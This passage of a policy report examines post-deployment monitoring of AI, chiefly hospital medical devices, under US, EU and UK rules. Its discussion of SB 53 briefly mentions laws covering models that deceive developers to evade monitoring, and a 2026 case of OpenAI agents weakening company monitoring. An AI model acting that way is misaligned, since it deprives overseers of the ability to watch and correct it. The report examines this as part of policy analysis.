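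Like Australia's standard for government AI, the memorandum sets no numerical limits. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which help outsiders see what an agency claims to do but don't show whether anyone reads the monitoring results. Outsiders could judge compliance better from an agency's action limits, along with a record of each time a result crossed one and what the agency did.

Bank supervisors went further much earlier. In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to compare models' predictions with actual outcomes and to have people independent of the developers check the models. The agencies also asked banks to review each model at least once a year and to apply the same principles to models they bought. This was guidance rather than law, but examiners could ask to see the work. Supervisors can revise such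 guidance without new legislation, so banks should check the current version.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that the law's "critical safety incidents" include death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to report deception before anyone is hurt. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Neither law would apply to the hospital's deterioration model, even if it missed many patients. The 2026 case in which OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring would count only if the agents had used deception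 and materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Why incident reports miss a gradual decline

The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. *Open Problems* points out that this excludes near misses. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose in an AI-generated discharge summary, the hospital learns that the tool is dangerous, but the provider doesn't have to report the error under Article 73.

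The definition is also hard to apply to harm that is visible only across many cases. Suppose the hospital model's sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%, so that it misses 150 of 500 deteriorating patients each month instead of 100. The fault accounts for 50 of the 150 misses, but nobody can tell which. If a patient dies after a missed alert, there is only a one in three chance that a working model would have caught the case. A doctor reviewing that death could reasonably conclude that the model had made an ordinary mistake, and might conclude the same about every other death.

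A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't help with this, because the reporting period starts only when someone recognises an incident. Measuring sensitivity regularly would reveal the fault within weeks. Rules that require incident reports but are vague about measurement are therefore likely to produce reports of sudden, obvious failures and few reports of drift.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new FDA review. This requirement suits hardware better than a model that needs regular retraining. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes how the agency built its frameworks for static devices.

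Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, which is submitted with the device, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

For the hospital's model, a plan might allow retraining on recent data every six months. The provider could release a new version only if it caught at least 80% of deteriorating patients in a reserved test set and the share caught fell by no more than three percentage points in any large subgroup. Adding a new input, such as nurses' notes, would fall outside the plan. Without the plan, a retrained model might have to wait five months for a new review. If it would catch 20 more patients a month, the delay would mean 100 more missed patients.

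The plan also makes the provider write down its acceptance criteria before it sees how a change performs. But it works only for changes that the provider foresaw. Routine drift is easy to plan for, but if the provider discovers that the model predicts the wrong thing, as the health-cost algorithm did, the repair would probably need a new review, even though it may be more urgent. Similarly, under the AI Act, if a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

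*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth companies, wants these plans for generative devices, along with manufacturer accountability and supervised trials involving both federal and state authorities.

### Rules still in preparation

The FDA has no final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It published a draft in January 2025, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing that guidance and issuing a first draft on generative AI. The agency had asked for views on generative devices in August 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the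 FDA had authorised any generative device. Hospitals still use generative tools for tasks such as drafting notes, because software for administrative work generally isn't a medical device.

In September 2025, the agency also asked how organisations measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions covered topics such as metrics, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment, but the request set no new expectations (Mondaq, 2025). Practitioners asked NIST similar questions that year.

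One result may be a contract with ECRI, the patient safety nonprofit. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced at an event in November 2026 that ECRI would help the FDA develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management. ECRI (2026) published the award on 3 December. Yesil (*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, 2026) adds that an advisory group of hospitals will take part, ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish dashboards, and recruitment will run until March 2027.

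Yesil calls this a nationwide surveillance system, which seems premature because hospitals have yet to help build the framework Schabacker described. If the year of data starts after recruitment ends, results are unlikely before 2028. The project could still compare the same device at many sites, which no single hospital can do. Meanwhile, hospitals can send individual cases to ECRI's reporting network. ECRI investigates the reports and shares its findings with whoever submitted them.

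Great Britain tightened its monitoring rules for all medical devices in June 2025, with a 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, like the EU and the US, moved more of its oversight of medical AI from approval into real-world use during 2026. He expects conditional authorisation and monitoring duties to benefit patients and developers only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. A recent NHS decision follows the same approach. According to Yesil, draft guidance would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial instead of full adoption.

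### How much monitoring takes place

The figure that advocates of stricter rules quote most often is that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after launch. Dolin and colleagues attribute it to a review, apparently *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which covered 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The review's 9.0% is a narrower figure, the share of devices whose public FDA documents described a prospective study for surveillance after launch.

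A company can monitor its device without mentioning a study in a public summary, or mention a study that it never finishes, so the 9% figure doesn't measure how many devices are monitored. It does show how little a hospital can learn about monitoring from the public record before buying a device. The figure doesn't contradict the survey of US hospitals in which 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some predictive models, because that survey asked hospitals about their own work.

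Lunde (2026) looked for evidence of benefit to patients. Of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, 34 had links to registered prospective trials and 12 had posted results. Only three devices (0.2%) had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with small and similar groups of patients.

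Three is a very low number, though not every device needs such a trial. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber on a scan, comparing its measurements with an expert's may be enough. Lunde's search would also have missed studies that nobody registered or that didn't name the device clearly. But even if it missed nine out of ten, only about 30 devices would have evidence on patient outcomes. Lunde partly blames the usual route to market, in which a company shows that its device is similar to an earlier one. The Congressional Research Service confirms that most AI devices took this route.

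The finding also affects how to read monitoring results. A device can stay as accurate as it was at launch for years without helping anyone, and a monitoring programme that tracks only accuracy would not detect the problem.

Recalls show that some faults are found. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The lack of a recall does not show that the other 890 devices are safe, because a company has to notice a fault before it can recall a product. For the same reason, the makers with the most recalls may include some of the best at monitoring.

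Reports of adverse events have the same weakness. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's reports for a similar number of devices and concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing their safety. One would expect this if staff can rarely tell whether a patient was missed because of a fault.

### The dispute over binding rules

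Few people in this debate oppose monitoring. They disagree about how much of it the law should specify.

*Open Problems* calls the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap, because incidents recorded in different ways can't be compared. Dolin and colleagues want statistical tests like theirs to become standard in health care. AMIA, which represents specialists in medical informatics, asked the FDA for continuous monitoring, measures beyond accuracy, and data sharing between institutions (*Washington Download*, 2025). The best argument for these proposals is that an organisation free to choose its own limits can choose ones it will never cross.

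There is also evidence that regulation can be burdensome. The EU delayed its rules after finding that compliance cost more than expected, partly because companies had to prepare for standards that didn't exist yet. A detailed rule can also be wrong. If a law had required every lender to investigate whenever the population stability index passed 0.25, a branch with 50 customers would have had a false alarm about a quarter of the time. Rules that slow the approval of repairs protect patients from bad updates but expose them to the old fault for longer.

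Some proposals fall between the two. Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, considers testing before launch necessary but insufficient for AI and argues for targeted surveillance afterwards. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a plan by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He wants Congress to create a separate framework so that these models are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Such centres have statisticians and plenty of patients, but the plan would do little for a rural hospital that buys all the models it uses.

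### Small deployers

Suppose a small hospital has 25 deteriorating patients a month instead of 500. It would need more than four months to see the 109 or so required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If a law required every hospital to test for a ten-point fall each month, this hospital's monthly results would be of little use in judging whether sensitivity had fallen that far.

Smaller hospitals don't need less staff time for monitoring either. Having two doctors grade 300 discharge summaries takes 100 hours whether the hospital writes 10,000 a month or 1,000. Schabacker's advice to ask who else uses a device, and whether those places are comparable, takes much less time to follow, but it only helps if someone has already measured performance there.

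If 20 hospitals of this size pooled their results, they would have 500 deteriorating patients a month and could detect a ten-point fall as quickly as a large hospital. But pooling can hide a failure at one hospital. If a broken laboratory feed cut sensitivity from 80% to 40% at one of the 20, the pooled figure would drop only to 78%. That hospital could easily see the fault in its own data, where the model would catch about 10 of 25 patients instead of 20. So a small hospital can watch for large local failures with a simple monthly count, while whoever holds the pooled data watches for moderate declines.

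The provider is usually in the best position to pool the data, since it knows all its customers and has to make the repair. The AI Act roughly follows this logic, in that it has providers gather data from deployers and places lighter duties on deployers. But a provider has a commercial reason to present its results favourably, so an outside body should be able to check the pooled data. ECRI's project might become such a body if enough hospitals join.

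The evidence favours binding rules on a few matters that don't depend on the type of system or the size of the hospital. The rules could require a provider to pool results from its customers, publish them by site and subgroup, and warn every customer when it finds a fault. They could also require a deployer to write down its action limits and name the person who can stop the system, which even a small hospital could do on one page. The choice of limits is better left to clinicians or loan officers who know the consequences of an error, but an inspector should be entitled to ask how they chose them.
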